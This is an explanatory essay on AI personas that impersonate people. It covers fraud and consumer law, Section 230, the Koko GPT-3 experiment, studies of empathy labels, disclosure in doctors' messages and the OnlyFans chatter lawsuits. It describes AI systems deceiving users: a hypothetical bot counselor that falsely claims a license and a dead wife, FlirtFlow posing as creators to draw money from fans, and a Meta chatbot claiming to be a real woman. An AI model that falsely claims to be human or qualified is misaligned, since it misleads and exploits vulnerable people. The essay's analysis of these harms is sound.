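# Deceptive Impersonation by AI Personas in Care, Advice and Relationships

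## What counts as impersonation, and when deception becomes fraud

An AI persona is a character, with a name, a manner and often a life story, that an AI system uses to talk to people. Companies and private users have built personas that act as friends, partners, therapists, doctors and financial advisers, and some that speak as a particular living or dead person. Impersonation means falsely presenting oneself as a particular person or a kind of person, such as a human or a doctor. Many personas do not do this. When one does, the people who talk to it may lose money, take bad advice or grow attached to someone who does not exist. Courts and regulators are still working out which of these harms existing law covers.

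In a hypothetical case, a company uses a language model, a program that generates text, to pose as a human grief counselor named Martin. Joan, whose husband died in March, found Martin through an app and has written to him most nights since the death. She has told him things about the last week in the hospital that she has not told her sister. Nobody at the company reads her messages. In replies that arrive within a minute, Martin claims that he is a licensed counselor, that he lost his own wife, and that he has been thinking about Joan all day. She has paid $900 for six months with him.

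### Four things a persona can misstate

Martin's messages mislead Joan about who is speaking, whether any human is present, what qualifications the speaker has, and what the speaker feels or wants. Distinguishing these is useful because a persona can be honest about some but not others.

A false identity is the most obvious kind of impersonation. Martin is invented, but the company could have used the name and photograph of a real counselor, which would have wronged that counselor as well as Joan. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes callers who clone a voice from a short recording and phone a relative with a made-up emergency. That deception only has to last for one phone call. Companion chatbots work more slowly, remembering birthdays and family names over months.

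Whether an identity is false is a separate question from whether a human is present. A hired writer who answers fan mail as a celebrity uses a false name, but a person still reads the mail. A celebrity may also license an AI twin, a system built from her own data to reply as she would, which uses her real name even though no human is reading.

Claims about qualifications are the easiest to check, since a state register shows whether the license exists. False ones may also do the most damage. *Chatbots Are Not People*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, warned in 2023 that companies could design charismatic systems to play therapists, doctors and lawyers, whose advice people give more weight than a friend's.

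Claims about feelings are harder to judge. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) sort machines by how human they are made to seem. A Level 0 machine is not designed to seem human at all. A robot vacuum, for example, has no face or voice, though its owner may name it. A Level 1 system has humanlike features but keeps reminding the user that it is a machine, which they think should be the norm for most applications. A Level 2 system uses "I", implies that it has aims of its own and does not correct users who believe it. Their example is an exercise coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!", and they think this level needs a strong reason, such as healthier habits. Level 3 systems present themselves as having emotions, desires and a lasting self. They would allow these only in extreme cases, such as talking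 someone out of suicide.

Martin is at Level 3. The scale is a workshop draft that isn't based on measurements, and a false license or stolen name does not raise a system's level. It also treats every claimed emotion as a lie, on the ground that machines cannot have emotions at present, although a footnote in the same paper professes agnosticism about AI sentience. Some claims of feeling are false whether or not machines can have emotions. A typical chatbot runs only when a message arrives, so Martin cannot have been thinking about Joan all day. Whether simulated affection is deceptive in itself is a harder question, which arises again with Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot that said it was a real woman.

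It also matters how much a person contributed to a message. In mediation, a person gets help with the wording (editing, translation, a draft) but still means the message, checks it and sends it. In delegation, a person lets someone or something else answer in their name, and whether that misleads depends mostly on whether the recipient knows. In substitution, the recipient believes a person is taking part, but there is only a persona, as with Martin. Joan would have much less to complain about if a real counselor had read her messages and approved each reply. But a counselor who approves two hundred replies an hour is not checking them in any sense Joan would recognize. The support service Koko, where people sent messages that AI had drafted, is a borderline case.

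### Fraud, deceptive practices and careless falsehood

Joan might say that the company defrauded her. Common-law fraud, the version that judges developed case by case, is hard to prove. In *Paragon Metals Holdings LLC v. Smith*, Griffiths (2026) listed five elements for the Delaware Supreme Court: a false representation, knowledge that it was false, intent to make the plaintiff act, justifiable reliance, and damages.

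"I am a licensed counselor" is a false statement, so Joan meets that requirement. The statement must also be material, meaning important enough to affect what she decides. Delaware does not list materiality as a separate element, but the reliance element covers it, because nobody can reasonably claim to have paid $900 on the strength of a trivial statement, such as Martin saying he liked jazz.

Knowledge is the hardest element of fraud to apply to AI personas, because a model can generate a claim to be licensed that no employee wrote or wanted. Delaware courts accept circumstantial evidence of recklessness, which would help Joan if the company had seen such claims in its logs and carried on. In 2026 a federal judge in California rejected a related excuse from Meta, which investors had sued over scam advertisements. Meta argued that software had screened the ads and no human had looked at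 them. The judge answered that Meta had chosen the software and could not plead ignorance because of it. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticizes the judge for passing over the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. That criticism seems right, and the judge later dismissed the case on other grounds, so the remark is weak support for anyone in Joan's position.

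Intent to induce means that the defendant wanted the plaintiff to act on the falsehood. Courts infer this intent from conduct. In *Paragon*, the founder of a car-parts company sold it for $100 million while hiding that two big customers were cutting their orders. He removed a customer's letter from an email to the buyers, routed a $300,000 rebate through a foreign affiliate and threw away his work phone. For an AI persona, the equivalent evidence would be the instructions its designers wrote, or a sales test showing that claiming a license brought in subscribers.

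The reliance ruling in the same case could help Joan. The buyers had spent $1 million investigating the company and still missed several red flags, and the trial court called them willfully blind. The Supreme Court reversed because willful blindness requires both a belief that the bad fact is probably true and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The buyers' trust, "while perhaps naïve", met neither requirement. On this reasoning, Joan's claim would not fail just because she missed a red flag such as a counselor who answers within a minute at three in the morning. But the buyers were relying on written warranties in a contract, and a court might be less generous about chat messages.

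Finally, Joan must prove loss. The company would point out that she got six months of conversation. If an openly artificial companion costs $120 for the same period, the company would put her loss at $780. In Delaware she need only show that every part of her claim is more likely than not, but many places require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud. That standard and the need to prove intent make the claim hard to win, as the business-law chapter *Fraud and Misrepresentation* explains.

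US consumer law requires less. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception, FTC (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect the consumer's decision. The test does not include knowledge or intent, and the agency does not have to prove actual injury, as the advertisers' association ANA (2025) notes in a legal outline. If a company targets a particular group, such as the elderly or the terminally ill, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. In Martin's case, that group might be the recently bereaved. Fine print may not be enough to protect the company, and a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the customer learns the truth later. Sellers are not responsible for unreasonable misunderstandings, such as the belief that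 all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an example the FTC quotes from an old decision.

Negligent misrepresentation covers false statements that a company made carelessly, without knowing they were false. In a 2018 passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, a California appeal court required a false statement of material fact, made "without reasonable ground for believing it to be true", intent that the other person rely on it, justifiable reliance, and resulting damage. Courts have applied the claim mainly to people who supply information for a living, such as accountants and bankers. It is debatable whether a company that runs a chatbot counselor belongs in that group.

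The table changes one fact in Joan's case at a time. In the original case, the company invented Martin's license in order to sell subscriptions, and Joan paid the $900 because of it.

| What changes | Fraud | Deceptive practice | Negligent misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Holds | Holds | Holds, as a fallback |
| Before paying, Joan saw a plain notice that Martin is unlicensed software, and the chats never contradicted it | Fails: no false statement | Probably fails: unlikely to mislead | Fails: no false statement |
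| The only falsehood is that Martin likes jazz | Fails: materiality | Fails: materiality | Fails: materiality |
| A contractor said that a licensed counselor wrote the replies, and the company never checked | Fails: knowledge, unless this was reckless | Holds | Holds |
| The company checked, and the contractor's forged papers would have fooled anyone | Fails: knowledge | Holds | Fails: reasonable ground for belief |
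| The license appeared on a test page that the company never meant customers to see | Fails: intent to induce | Arguable | Fails: intent to induce |
| Joan knew that there was no counselor and paid anyway | Fails: reliance | Holds: the test is the reasonable customer | Fails: reliance |
| Joan canceled during a free trial | Fails: loss | Holds | Fails: loss |

The conduct would still count as a deceptive practice under most of the changes, but this category gives Joan the least control because only the FTC can bring a case under the FTC Act. She would have to hope that it did, or turn to her state's consumer law.

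### Wrong without fraud, and harm without deception

Suppose that Martin had been free from the start. Joan would have lost no money and would have no fraud claim. She would still have a grievance, even if the conversations had cheered her up, because she agreed to confide in a person and Martin was an AI. She described her husband's death to what she took for a widower, asked after his late wife, and perhaps stayed up so as not to keep him waiting. Leibo and colleagues worry that a system that imitates the signals of a person can make users feel that they owe it something, and that a company can then exploit the feeling.

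People can also be harmed without being lied to. Someone may follow bad advice about a drug dose from a chatbot that said from the start that it was a program. People can also become attached without believing anything false. US soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and battlefield promotions to the Packbot robots that accompanied their units, and some risked their lives to protect them. As Leibo and colleagues retell it, the soldiers knew that the robots could not suffer. Public Citizen goes further and claims that even a clearly labeled chatbot can trick people into sensing a mind behind the words. It cites ELIZA, a simple program of the 1960s whose users quickly formed a relationship with it. A label would have told Joan that no counselor was there, but she might still have felt that Martin cared.

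The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the danger reached well beyond people like Joan. In a May 2023 essay for The Atlantic, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called such systems "counterfeit people" and compared making them to counterfeiting money, which societies punish because it destroys trust. The legal scholar John Danaher reconstructed the argument in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* (2024), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. On his account, the argument starts from the fact that people naturally trust whatever behaves like a person. Once fakes are common, nobody can assume a stranger online is real, and checking may become impossible. The rich and powerful, who control the technology, can use the fakes to frighten and steer everyone else, and many people will stop paying attention. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the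 governed, so counterfeit people threaten it, and the law should forbid making them or passing them along. Dennett wanted watermarks like the pattern that protects banknotes, "horrific penalties" for removing them, and liability for the makers.

Danaher accepts that AI can be used to manipulate people but doubts that its resemblance to persons is the main reason, because many kinds of AI threaten freedom whether or not they resemble people. This objection is strong against Dennett's argument about manipulation. A feed that picks which posts a voter sees can influence her without pretending to be anybody, and a ban on counterfeit people would not cover it. The objection is weaker against his argument about trust. If Joan finds out about Martin, she has a reason to doubt the next counselor she meets online, who may be real, and that doubt comes entirely from how well Martin passed for a man.

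### Section 230

Holding the makers liable, as Dennett wanted, raises a problem specific to the United States. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. *Section 230*, Holmes's overview for the Congressional Research Service, explains that this protection does not cover information the service developed itself. If a swindler writes his own lies on a dating site, he can be held liable, but the site usually can't. A company whose model writes Martin's messages looks much more like their author. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, has said in remarks quoted by Reason that a service that helps create the content gets no immunity.

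The judge in the Meta case made much the same distinction on March 24, 2026, in two suits over advertisements for a scheme to inflate cheap Chinese stocks. The judge denied Meta Section 230 immunity in *Bouck*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images, but allowed it in *Suddeth*, where they complained that Meta's algorithms had spread ads that the scammers wrote. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June. According to Goldman, the argument that got them past Section 230 also defeated their case, because if Meta's own false statements sold the stock, this was a securities case, and a 1998 federal law bars suits of that type under state law.

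Neither ruling concerned a chatbot. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's law firm note *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described protection for newer generative AI features as a question courts had yet to answer. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, had not raised Section 230 as a defense in one closely watched suit, according to a source who spoke to Fortune (2025). A federal appeals panel in California held in August 2026 that Meta could not immediately appeal after losing on a Section 230 defense. Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) criticizes that ruling because it will make services go through long and costly litigation before they can appeal.

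## Koko: support messages drafted by AI and sent by people

Koko is a free online service where people in distress ask for support and other users, who are not professionals, write back. In October 2022 it let those helpers use GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, to draft their replies. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the test on Twitter the following January and said it involved about 30,000 messages and 4,000 people. The case differs from that of Martin, the invented grief counselor, because a real person chose to send each message. The announcement still caused an uproar because many readers took it to mean that vulnerable people had received sympathetic messages written by a machine without knowing it.

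Ars Technica and Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) describe how people asked for help through Koko on the chat platform Discord. A Koko bot asked the person to choose a topic, such as family or eating disorders, then to write down the problem and pick out their most negative thought about it. The bot forwarded the answers to another user, who would normally choose an opening line and add a few sentences. When Vice tried the service, the opening lines for replying to somebody who had trouble loving themselves included "I've been there" and "Sorry to hear this :(", so Koko supplied some of the words even without GPT-3.

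During the test, a helper could ask for a GPT-3 draft and then edit it, send it unchanged or reject it. Morris told Gizmodo, for *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that recipients saw a note with the message saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". It is uncertain how carefully helpers checked the drafts. Morris wrote of humans "supervising the AI as needed" in a tweet quoted in InsideHook's *This Mental Health Service Used an AI Chatbot Without Telling Its Customers*, and he later told Vice that he had begun to recognize replies that helpers had left largely unedited.

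According to Morris, recipients rated the AI-drafted messages significantly higher than messages people had written alone, and response times halved, to well under a minute. Koko still withdrew the feature after a few days. Morris wrote that it didn't work once people "learned the messages were co-created by a machine", and that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty."

The ratings are weak evidence that the drafts were better. Morris tweeted a significance level but not the size of the difference. Helpers also chose when to use the bot, so the AI-drafted messages may have come from keener helpers or answered easier requests. A randomized trial described in *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and well-being, is more convincing. People who received AI suggestions while answering someone in distress improved more than a control group in the empathy they expressed, especially if they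 had struggled with it at first. There was no evidence that they relied too much on the tool.

### Who had "learned" about the AI

Morris's tweet reads as though Koko had hidden the AI from recipients and then told them. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported it that way, as did Ars Technica. Morris said this was a misunderstanding. He told Gizmodo that the "people" who had learned about the AI were he and his team, and that users had known from the start, because Koko explained the feature when they joined and every AI-assisted message carried a note saying so. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) is a revised version that includes his account.

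He also tweeted that the feature was opt-in and that "everyone knew" about it. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* objects that no outsider could check this claim, that the note was cryptic, and that it was unclear how anyone could opt out. The last objection is a good one, because only the helper, not the person asking for help, could choose whether to use GPT-3.

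If Morris is right about the note, the recipients could see it when they rated the messages highly. If so, the test provides no evidence that disclosure spoiled the messages for them. Koko's staff, who had read a great many of the replies, were the ones who felt they were empty.

It is unknown how recipients understood the note, because Gizmodo, Vice and New Scientist quote nobody who received one of the messages. Every request on Koko already passed through a bot, so recipients could easily have thought "in collaboration with Koko Bot" described how the message was delivered. Morris cited users' familiarity with the bot as a defense, but that familiarity may have made the note less informative. Koko also promised on Discord to connect people with "real people who truly get you".

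Critics also complained that nobody had agreed to be part of an experiment. Researchers who experiment on people normally need their informed consent and the approval of an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects. Koko had no such approval. Morris argued that users consented to the service when they joined, that the test added no risk and involved no deception, and that Koko collected no names or email addresses. He said the work would have counted as exempt at a university. But universities usually leave that decision to the board, since researchers are poor judges of their own projects. According to Koko's website, most of its more than 2 million users were adolescents, who generally can't consent to research on their own.

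Gizmodo reported that Koko did not need a board's approval because it was a private company working outside formal medicine. A fraud claim would also have failed, because the service was free. Critics therefore raised mostly ethical objections. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that a company trying something outside the standard of care should "overly disclose" what it is doing. In Vice, the linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable if the AI suggested something harmful, and whether Koko was pushing that responsibility onto the volunteers who chose to use the AI. Her question applies whenever a person approves messages drafted by AI. An untrained volunteer may not recognize a dangerous reply, especially if it is well written.

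### Whether the same words comfort less from a machine

Psychologists can test Morris's remark about simulated empathy by showing people similar messages under different labels. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak did so in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). They had 501 people, mostly in the United States, record a description of a complicated situation in their lives. Either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat then wrote each person a reply, with human and AI replies kept to similar lengths. The 456 people who came back read their reply under a label naming a human or Bing Chat as the author, and many of the labels were false.

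The label clearly affected how heard people felt. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 5.81 if they thought a human had replied and 5.13 if they thought Bing Chat had. These averages come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reanalyzes the study's public data. The gap is about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much scores vary), which psychologists generally consider a medium-sized effect. The true author had almost as large an effect in the opposite direction. Replies written by Bing Chat averaged 5.74, and those written by humans averaged 5.17.

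Wakslak says in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". When replies were labeled honestly, people felt about equally heard by AI and by humans, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also points out. However, the humans who replied were untrained strangers, and a good friend might have done better.

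In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave participants AI-written replies and varied only whether the replies were labelled as human or AI. Over nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while another participant, or an AI, supposedly wrote an answer. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the procedure with a newer model and 272 participants, and found a difference of 0.47.

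Rubin and colleagues found that participants who suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic and supportive. This result is especially relevant to Koko because it may mean that even partial help from AI makes a message seem less warm. But the experimenters did not assign the suspicion at random, and a flat reply could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating. Zhao found only a faint trend in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

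Evidence that people rate advice lower when they think an AI wrote it is mixed. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found little evidence of such a penalty in two experiments on advice for someone facing a breakup. In the first, with 641 participants, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, but the effect of the labels did not reach the study's threshold for significance. The second had 500 participants. In both, the breakup was imagined and participants had not confided in anyone. People who are upset may find it harder to judge AI advice fairly.

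In the first experiment, the researchers reminded participants three times who had supposedly written the advice, but still had to exclude 288 of the original 931 for failing to recall their instructions correctly. So a person in distress might well overlook a short note about Koko Bot.

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found cases in which an AI label helped. Participants imagined arriving late for work at a university bookstore and heard a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about how they felt, then listened to a recorded message of support. This message was the same for everyone, but some believed it came from a coworker and others from an AI system. Among 600 people, those in the AI group were less afraid of being judged, and their anxiety averaged 3.19 out of 5, compared with 3.73 in the coworker group. A second study,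 with 1,099 people, found a smaller benefit, which also held when the human was a stranger at a support hotline. The slights were minor and the researchers measured the effects immediately, so the result may not carry over to grief or a crisis. It suggests that someone who is ashamed of their problem might prefer to know that no human has read about it.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would write each reply, and labeled every source truthfully. In three studies with between 152 and 196 people each, participants chose a human in 57% to 62% of trials but rated the AI replies higher. The gap in ratings shrank sharply when the researchers used human replies that earlier work had selected for their quality. Someone who asked for a person and secretly got a machine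 has been denied their choice, even if they liked the reply.

A Koko helper could expect some benefit from removing the note that disclosed the AI. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, an AI reply did best when people thought a human had written it. But the same reply, honestly labeled, did about as well as an untrained human's honestly labeled reply, so a helper who discloses the AI gives up only the extra comfort that comes from a false belief. The size of that extra comfort is evidence that the hidden fact matters to the recipient. Concealment is also risky because a recipient who was comforted by the message may later learn where it came from. The experiments don't show how that person would feel, because participants were told the supposed author before they read anything.

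### One message from a doctor

A message does not need an honest label every time software is involved. Suppose Dr. Weiss's patient Paul receives this: "I've looked at your blood test. Your potassium is slightly high, so please stop using the salt substitute and come in for another test next week. I'm not worried." The wording is the same in each row of the table, apart from the translation.

| How the message came about | What Paul may wrongly believe | Is it material? |
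|---|---|---|
| Dr. Weiss wrote it and software corrected the spelling | That she spells well | No |
| She wrote it in English and software translated it into Polish | That she chose these exact words, or that he could phone her and speak Polish | Usually not, unless an error changes the advice |
| AI drafted it; she read the results, checked the draft and sent it | That she found the words herself | Not for the medical advice, though patients may care |
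| AI drafted and sent it, and she never saw it | That she has looked at his results and is not worried | Yes |
| AI sent it in her name after she had left the practice | That she is still his doctor and will read his answer | Yes |

In the first three rows, Dr. Weiss's statements about herself are true. She did look at the test and she isn't worried. In the fourth row they are false, even if the AI read the result correctly. This matters because Paul might have phoned the practice or asked for a doctor to check if he had known. The fourth row is no longer mediation, because no doctor has made the judgment that he thinks he is relying on. The practice could fix this with a plain notice that the message is automatic and that Dr. Weiss hasn't reviewed his results.

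The same notice would not be enough in the fifth row. If Paul's heart starts to flutter that evening and he writes back, he needs to know that Dr. Weiss has gone and who has taken over his care. A note that AI helped with the message would be true, but it would not correct his more dangerous mistake, the belief that Dr. Weiss is still caring for him.

Translation is in one respect riskier than drafting, though it seems more innocent. Dr. Weiss can read an English draft and correct it. If she doesn't know Polish, she can't tell that the software has turned "stop using" into "use less of", and Paul can't see the original. It would be sensible to tell him that software translated the message and to attach the English version, so he can ask someone about it.

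The third row is the most disputable. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes experiments in which people read identical medical advice labeled as written by a human, an AI, or both. In the first study, 1,050 people rated the advice as less empathic and less reliable when the label named both a human and an AI than when it named only a human. The differences were fairly small, at 0.26 and 0.29 standard deviations, but advice with the joint label was rated no better than advice labeled as written by AI alone. Festor and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, add that people were less willing to follow medical advice they believed AI had even partly created.

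That is a reason to call the AI's part material, since knowing about it can apparently change what a patient does. But the advice in the experiment was identical, so the label made people trust the advice less even though it was no worse. If Paul keeps using the salt substitute because he saw the word "AI", disclosure has harmed him.

The wording of a label may matter too. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran experiments with 4,976 people and concluded that readers distrusted headlines with that label because they assumed AI had done everything. A bare "AI-generated" on Paul's message could make him think, wrongly, that no doctor had seen his results. Dr. Weiss would do better to write that she had checked the results herself and used software to help with the wording. For a routine potassium result, leaving this out seems a minor fault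 at most, provided she did check the results.

### Secretaries, ghostwriters and apologies

A message that its supposed sender never read can deceive the recipient whether a person or an AI wrote it. A secretary who types what Dr. Weiss dictates is doing much the same job as a spell-checker, and one who signs "for Dr. Weiss" is openly answering on her behalf. But a secretary who sends Paul "I'm not worried" in Dr. Weiss's name without asking her deceives him just as the AI did. The hired writers who answer fans as an OnlyFans creator raise the same problem.

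Custom also matters, because sending a message unread is deceptive only when the recipient reasonably assumes that the named person has considered it, as Paul does. Most of the audience for a senator's speech knows that she may have had a speechwriter, and she has to answer for what it says. A dentist's office can send 900 birthday cards that the dentist has never seen, and hardly anyone will assume that he was thinking of them.

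Personal messages are a harder case. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the handsome Christian woos Roxane with words Cyrano wrote for him. Christian approves of the words and means them, so he would pass a test based only on whether he had reviewed the message. Roxane is still badly misled, because she falls in love with the mind behind the letters and believes it is Christian's.

Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, discusses a case in which Jamie has been arguing by text with a partner, Kia. Jamie pastes the messages into ChatGPT, reviews the answers it generates and sends them. They express what Jamie means better than Jamie could have, and Kia makes peace. Battisti thinks that Jamie has wronged Kia, but rejects three explanations of why. Hiding the use of ChatGPT doesn't explain the wrong, because Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie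 had admitted it. Jamie's lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because nobody blames people who find it easy to apologize. And using ChatGPT needn't show a lack of commitment, since an awkward partner may turn to it precisely because the relationship matters.

Battisti's own explanation distinguishes two kinds of duty. Someone who has promised to mow the lawn and does it badly can pay a gardener, because only the result matters. But someone whose partner's sister has died can't pay a psychologist to console the partner instead, even one who would do it better, because the partner wants the comfort to come from them. Battisti puts apologies in this second group and requires them to have "second-person authenticity", meaning authenticity that the other person in the relationship can recognize. First, the person must be the author of the act, by going through the thinking and feeling that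 produce it. Second, the act must fit the character the person has shown in the relationship so far. A model that had learned Jamie's style from old messages might satisfy the second condition, but Jamie would still fail the first.

Battisti dismisses the first explanation, concealment, too quickly. If Kia were told that ChatGPT had written the apology, she might well be disappointed, and the apology may be a poor one, but she would not be misled and could decide how much it was worth. If she isn't told, she will probably treat the wording as evidence that Jamie understands what went wrong. She is then mistaken about something that affects whether she forgives Jamie, so she has been deceived on a material point, even though Jamie read every message and is truly sorry.

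The authorship condition may also be too strict. Someone could spend an evening with ChatGPT, rejecting five drafts because they excuse too much and keeping the sixth because it names what he is ashamed of. He would have done much of the thinking and feeling that Battisti wants. Battisti does allow for degrees. Correcting grammar is different from writing the message, and translation may even help a couple who argue in a language one of them barely speaks. He also discloses using ChatGPT to check his own article for typos.

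One objection is that people have always asked friends how to apologize. Battisti replies that it depends on the kind of help. A friend who asks questions until Jamie sees what went wrong leaves the apology to Jamie, and ChatGPT can be used this way too. A friend who dictates the texts creates the same problem as ChatGPT, and Battisti accepts that people may have been too relaxed about that kind of help. But friends get tired, refuse, or say that Jamie ought to do it alone, while a chatbot is always available.

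Koko's helpers and recipients were strangers, so a reply did not have to fit a shared history. The authorship condition still matters somewhat, because Koko offered the attention of "people like you", and part of the comfort came from another person making the effort to reply. A helper who rewrote a GPT-3 draft to match her own experience made some effort, but one who approved it at a glance made very little. If the draft she approved claimed an experience she had never had, she was also lying about her own life.

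Battisti leaves open whether doctors owe their patients anything similar. He suggests that conveying a diagnosis, where clarity matters most, may differ from comforting someone frightened by it. Dr. Weiss could reasonably let AI draft the note about potassium. If the blood test had pointed to leukemia, Paul might want the clearest possible explanation, whoever drafted it, but still expect her to comfort him in her own words.

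## OnlyFans: hired writers and AI answering as the creator

OnlyFans is a subscription site, best known for pornography, where fans pay for a creator's photos and videos and for private messages with that creator. Subscriptions cost from $4.99 to $50 a month. OnlyFans told the British regulator Ofcom that creators also set their own prices for custom content and interactions. The company keeps 20% of what creators earn. Many creators do not write their own messages. Management agencies hire workers, called chatters, to answer in the creator's name, and some agencies have handed part or all of the job to AI.

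A lot of the selling happens in these messages, so a chatter who keeps a fan talking can keep selling to him. Hagens Berman's *OnlyFans Chatters*, a web page by a law firm that is suing the company, puts subscription revenue at $522 million in the 2022 fiscal year and all other revenue, which would include tips and pay-per-view videos, at $568 million. In 2019, subscriptions brought in more than everything else combined.

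Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don’t have to* (2024) showed that AI was already doing some of this work. Luc Jaris, whose NEO Agency managed about 70 creators, told Reuters that perhaps half of them used its chatbot, FlirtFlow. The bot started with small talk to learn where a fan lived, why he hated his boss and what his dog was called. Without that, Jaris asked, "How are you supposed to get money out of him?" He thought FlirtFlow worked best on accounts so busy that even 14 chatters might be too few, and that fans of smaller accounts were more likely to get suspicious because they were used to very personal replies.

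FlirtFlow could write and send messages with no human involved. Botly, an Australian product that cost $15 a month, drafted replies that a creator or chatter could then edit or send. OnlyFans's terms at the time read: "You cannot use an AI chatbot to write chats or direct messages." Botly's founder, Kyle Hartley, said his software got around this because a human still had to press send, but that is a poor argument because the rule is about who writes the message.

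Botly resembles the tool that Koko gave its helpers, but the person approving the draft may be different. Koko's recipients expected to hear from a stranger, and that stranger approved the draft. On OnlyFans, a chatter may approve it instead of the creator, and however carefully the chatter reads it, the creator still hasn't seen it.

It is unclear whether OnlyFans's outright ban on chatbots still stands in 2026. The rules on pictures and video are better documented. AI-made content must clearly show the verified creator and carry a label such as "#ai", according to Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned*. AI Creator Ops, an anonymous guide for people who run AI accounts, lists similar rules, last checked in May 2026. OnlyFans also has a general rule against "misleading or deceptive conduct", which ought to cover a bot that poses as a creator even if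 the chatbot ban has lapsed. Software companies leave compliance to their customers. For example, ChatBooster's *Acceptable Use Policy* makes users of its tool for drafting and sending messages responsible for obeying OnlyFans's terms.

### What subscribers alleged

On July 29, 2024, a group of subscribers sued OnlyFans's parent company and eight agencies in a federal court in California. The case, *N.Z. v. Fenix International*, is mainly about human chatters, but most of its arguments would also apply to AI ones. According to ClassAction.org's summary of the 127-page complaint, *OnlyFans Lawsuit Alleges Subscribers Unknowingly Talk with Paid ‘Chatters’*, the agencies allegedly hired cheap labor, often in the Philippines or Venezuela, and trained the chatters to exploit fans' emotional attachment. The chatters allegedly never admitted they were not the creator, and insisted they were if a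 fan asked.

The subscribers also blamed OnlyFans. The company listed among its "core values" helping creators to "foster authentic relationships" with fans, and its subscription page offered "Direct message with this user" as a benefit. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans*, quotes these promises and the subscribers' reasons for thinking that OnlyFans knew about the chatters: some accounts sent enormous numbers of messages, people logged in to the same account from many places, and fans complained.

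OnlyFans told Ofcom that it screens all content on the site, including direct messages. A screener looking for illegal material would see what a message said but not who typed it, so this adds less to the case than it seems to. Simultaneous logins to the same account from Manila and Los Angeles would be much stronger evidence of a chatter.

Businesses were faking companionship online long before OnlyFans chatters. In *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*, Goldman describes dating services that kept displaying the profiles of people who had left, and the affair site Ashley Madison, which sent automated messages that customers had to pay to answer. He expects many more lawsuits as AI takes over online conversation.

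An opinion piece, Riverfront Times' *OnlyFans faces another class action suit from five more anonymous plaintiffs*, defends the chatters by comparing them to the extra baristas a busy coffee shop hires, and the whole exchange to a film whose audience knows that the actors are acting. A fan can enjoy a performance of affection without believing in it, and someone who subscribes to a star with a vast following might guess that she has help. But coffee tastes the same whoever makes it, while OnlyFans advertised messages with a particular person, so a fan who knows that her affection is an act may still care whether she is the one performing it.

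### The rulings of December 2025 and May 2026

On April 9, 2025, Judge Fred Slaughter declined to dismiss the case and allowed the subscribers to remain anonymous, as Law360's *Class Suit Against OnlyFans Over ‘Chatter’ Scheme May Proceed Anonymously* (2025) reported. On December 12, 2025, he dismissed the case but let them file an improved complaint. He ruled on that complaint on May 19, 2026.

| Claim | Result in May 2026 | Main reason |
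|---|---|---|
| Racketeering | Failed permanently | Section 230 protected OnlyFans; the subscribers did not show a coordinated criminal enterprise |
| Fraud | Failed permanently | No specific statement that each subscriber saw and relied on; OnlyFans's disclosures |
| Contract: the promise of direct messages | Failed | The promise was outside the terms of service |
| Contract: reasonable care and skill | Failed | OnlyFans had no contractual duty to monitor for chatters |
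| Contract: good faith | Failed | The claim would have added duties that the terms did not contain |
| Contract: the terms that creators accept | Failed | Those terms gave fans no right to enforce them |
| Unfair competition, against the agencies | Failed, but subscribers may amend it | No specific statements by the agencies |
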